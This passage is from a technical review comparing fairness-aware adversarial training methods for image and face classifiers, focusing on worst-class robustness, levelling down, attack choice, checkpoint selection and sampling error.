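| SpecNorm | 86.4%, 66.3% | 73.5%, 14.1% | 65.7%, 30.9% |
| Sy-FAR | 89.4%, 70.7% | 78.2%, 48.9% | 67.8%, 33.7% |

Sy-FAR has the best average and worst-class robustness in all three tests, and its accuracy on unmodified faces is at least as high as that of the other methods. It therefore improves worst-class robustness without losing average robustness or clean accuracy relative to them. This is consistent with the models above, which describe the best possible classifiers. The first adversarially trained network recognised one person in only 2.5% of attacked photographs, so it was far from the best possible and all three measures could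 improve at once. The other methods also further trained an adversarially trained network, and some of their lead may come from the extra epochs.

When the ten people included two sisters, FAAL raised average robustness slightly but left one person with almost no protection, although it had protected the weakest class well on CIFAR-10. Differences in the software may partly explain this, since Najjar and colleagues found FAAL almost five times as slow as adversarial training, while its developers found that it took only about 2% longer than TRADES.

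They also measured which people the model mistook others for, since an attacker may want to impersonate a particular person. In the test with the sisters, the most common wrong answer made up 53% of all errors with FAAL, 45% with SpecNorm, 24% with adversarial training and 20% with Sy-FAR. FAAL and SpecNorm, which were designed to protect weak classes, thus put one person at a much higher risk of impersonation than plain adversarial training did.

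### Gaps that close from above

Levelling down means that a gap narrows because the strong groups get worse. Zhao and colleagues produced an example when, as a test, they replaced their temperature rule with fixed temperatures of 0.5 for the hard classes and 5 for the easy ones. Compared with RSLAD, the spread between classes fell from 0.304 to 0.251, slightly below ABSLD's 0.256. But average robustness also fell, from 51.3% to 45.3%, and worst-class robustness fell from 25.5% to 24.4%. Ranking the three networks by spread alone would therefore favour the one whose worst class is least robust.

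On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, ABSLD itself raised the robustness of the weakest class by 5.5 points but lowered the average over all ten classes by 1.0, so the other nine classes lost 15.5 points in total, or about 1.7 each on average. Zhao and colleagues found that four hard classes improved under PGD. If the same is true under AutoAttack, the losses fell on about six easier classes and averaged more than 1.7 points each.

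For Sy-FAR, the published figures allow a direct check, because the worst class's accuracy plus the gap equals the best class's accuracy.

| Test | Worst class, adversarial training to Sy-FAR | Best class, adversarial training to Sy-FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Ten celebrities | 2.5% to 70.7% | 95.1% to 100% |
| With two sisters | 28.7% to 48.9% | 96.0% to 97.2% |
| Vision Transformer | 32.3% to 33.7% | 93.9% to 92.2% |

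In the first two tests, the gap between the most and least robust groups narrowed entirely because the least robust group improved. With the Vision Transformer, the gap narrowed by 3.1 points, and more than half of that came from a decline in the most robust group. Average robustness still rose by 4.6 points, so most of the benefit went to people in the groups between these two.

Whether it is acceptable to lower robustness for the strongest groups depends on what the robustness protects. If an attacker can choose which class to attack, as with a road-sign reader, the system is only as safe as its least robust class, and some loss on the most robust class may do little harm. But when the groups are people who rely on the system for their own safety, lowering any group's robustness makes its members less safe.

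### Weak attacks

Zhao and colleagues tested the same networks against several attacks, so their results show how a method's apparent benefit depends on the attack. The table gives the difference in worst-class robustness between each method and its baseline for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The baseline is RSLAD for ABSLD and TRADES for the other methods.

| Method | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
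|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | +0.5 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| CFA | +0.2 | +2.9 | +0.8 |
| WAT | +3.0 | +5.4 | +3.6 |
| DAFA | +3.2 | +5.2 | +3.1 |
| BAT | −2.8 | −7.7 | −5.2 |
| ABSLD | +5.8 | +8.0 | +5.5 |

Evaluating with PGD overstates the benefit of CFA, WAT, DAFA and ABSLD by about two points each, which is most of CFA's apparent gain, and understates the benefit of FRL by one point. Average robust accuracy changes even more with the choice of attack. BAT has the highest average under FGSM, at 61.0%, but falls to 48.2% under AutoAttack, level with TRADES.

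AutoAttack does not represent every threat. The usual AutoAttack test makes small changes to every pixel, whereas the spectacles attack makes large changes to only a few.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Worst-class robustness swings by several points between neighbouring epochs, so the results depend on which checkpoint is kept. For every method, Zhao and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-class robustness. They do not state whether they measured this on the test images. If they did, the published scores are somewhat too high. For example, if ten checkpoints were equally robust but their measured scores varied with a standard deviation of one point because of the choice of test images, the best of the ten would look about 1.5 points better than it is. A method that trains for 300 epochs, as ABSLD does, also has more checkpoints to choose from than one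 that trains for 110. Measuring on separate validation images, as Li and Liu did for WAT's class weights, avoids the problem.

The rule for choosing which epoch to keep also affects the baseline's score. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the weakest class under TRADES had a robust accuracy of 25.9%, while the DAFA, WAT and FAAL papers had reported between 20.7% and 21.7% for similar networks on the same dataset. DAFA itself scored 30.5% in its original paper and 29.0% in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, but its gain over TRADES shrank from 9.2 points to 3.1. Other training settings may have contributed. Even so, a developer can probably get a good part of the benefit of some fairness methods by training with ordinary TRADES and keeping a different epoch.

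### The sampling error of a worst-class score

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. If a network resists attack on a share p of all possible images of a class, its score on n random ones has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For ABSLD's weakest class, with p = 0.31 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 1.46 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 28.1% to 33.9%. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about two points if their errors are independent. ABSLD's lead of 1.5 points over WAT could therefore easily be due to chance, while its lead of 5.5 points over RSLAD is 2.7 standard errors.

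Both networks are tested on the same images, which usually makes the comparison more precise than this. Suppose that only the first network resists attack on 100 of the images and only the second on 45. The lead is again 5.5 points, but the standard error is 1.2 points. Researchers could publish these two counts without running any more experiments.

The lowest of several measured scores is also biased downward. If two classes both have a true robustness of 31%, the lower of their measured scores will average about 30.2%. If all ten classes have that true robustness, the lowest score will average about 28.7%. The bias grows as the classes become more equal, so a worst-class score slightly understates what a successful fairness method has achieved.

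Robustness estimates for individual classes are less certain when each class has fewer test images. CIFAR-100 has 100 per class and Tiny-ImageNet 50, which is why Zhao and colleagues average the weakest tenth of the classes. On Tiny-ImageNet that tenth contains 1,000 images. Under attack, the RSLAD model classifies nine of them correctly (0.9%) and the ABSLD model 23 (2.3%), so the trade-off ratio of 0.77 in the earlier table depends on a difference of 14 images. The CIFAR-10 ratio of 0.18 is also rough, because the one-point loss in average robustness has a margin of error of about 1.4 points if the errors are independent.

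The celebrity tests use a tenth of roughly 300 photographs per person, or about 30 test images each. The number appears to be even smaller, between 16 and 20, based on the proportions in the published confusion matrices. With 30 images and a true robustness of 50%, the standard error of measured robustness is about nine percentage points.

Najjar and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times, which reduces the effect of random variation in training but not the effect of which test photographs were chosen, unless each run used different ones. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs. Lee and colleagues trained three networks for each setting, and the worst-class scores of TRADES and DAFA had margins of error of about one point, in addition to the sampling error. A lead of two or three points from a single run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

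### Tests on race and sex

Most of the figures above concern classes such as cats and trucks. There is much less evidence from shared protocols for demographic groups. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023; not the 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues) reports separate true-positive and true-negative rates for Black and white people in the Adult income data after three kinds of fair adversarial training. It also covers COMPAS, a set of criminal records. Unlike Rivas and Frank, it includes attacks aimed at fairness itself. Its figures by race, like Rivas and Frank's figures by sex, come from tables of personal data, so they do not show how a network that works on photographs would behave.

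Najjar and colleagues compared men and women in photographs. When the dataset included the two sisters, the system recognised men in attacked photographs more often than women, by 36 points under FAAL and 32 under SpecNorm. The gap was eight points under adversarial training and four under Sy-FAR, in favour of women. But each group has only five people, so failing to recognise one woman can lower the average for women by up to 20 points. The researchers also chose sisters rather than brothers as the pair that is hard to tell apart, so part of the gap reflects that choice and not a general difference between the sexes.

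Their proof that symmetry between individuals carries over to any grouping similarly covers only errors that cross from one group to the other, such as when the system mistakes a woman for a man. It doesn't restrict errors within a group, so women could still be easier to attack than men if the attacks made the system mistake them for other women.

A dataset such as UTKFace, with thousands of people, would give a better test, but its groups also become small when subdivided. If one race makes up a tenth of a test set of 4,000 faces, its score is computed from 400 images and has a 95% margin of error of about five points. For a single age range within that race, the margin could easily be 10 points or more, which is larger than most of the gains from the methods above.

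The networks in these comparisons also perform narrow tasks, with at most 200 possible answers. A large pretrained model learns from far more varied data before adversarial training, so the initial gaps between its groups may be different, and the trade-offs measured here may not apply to it.
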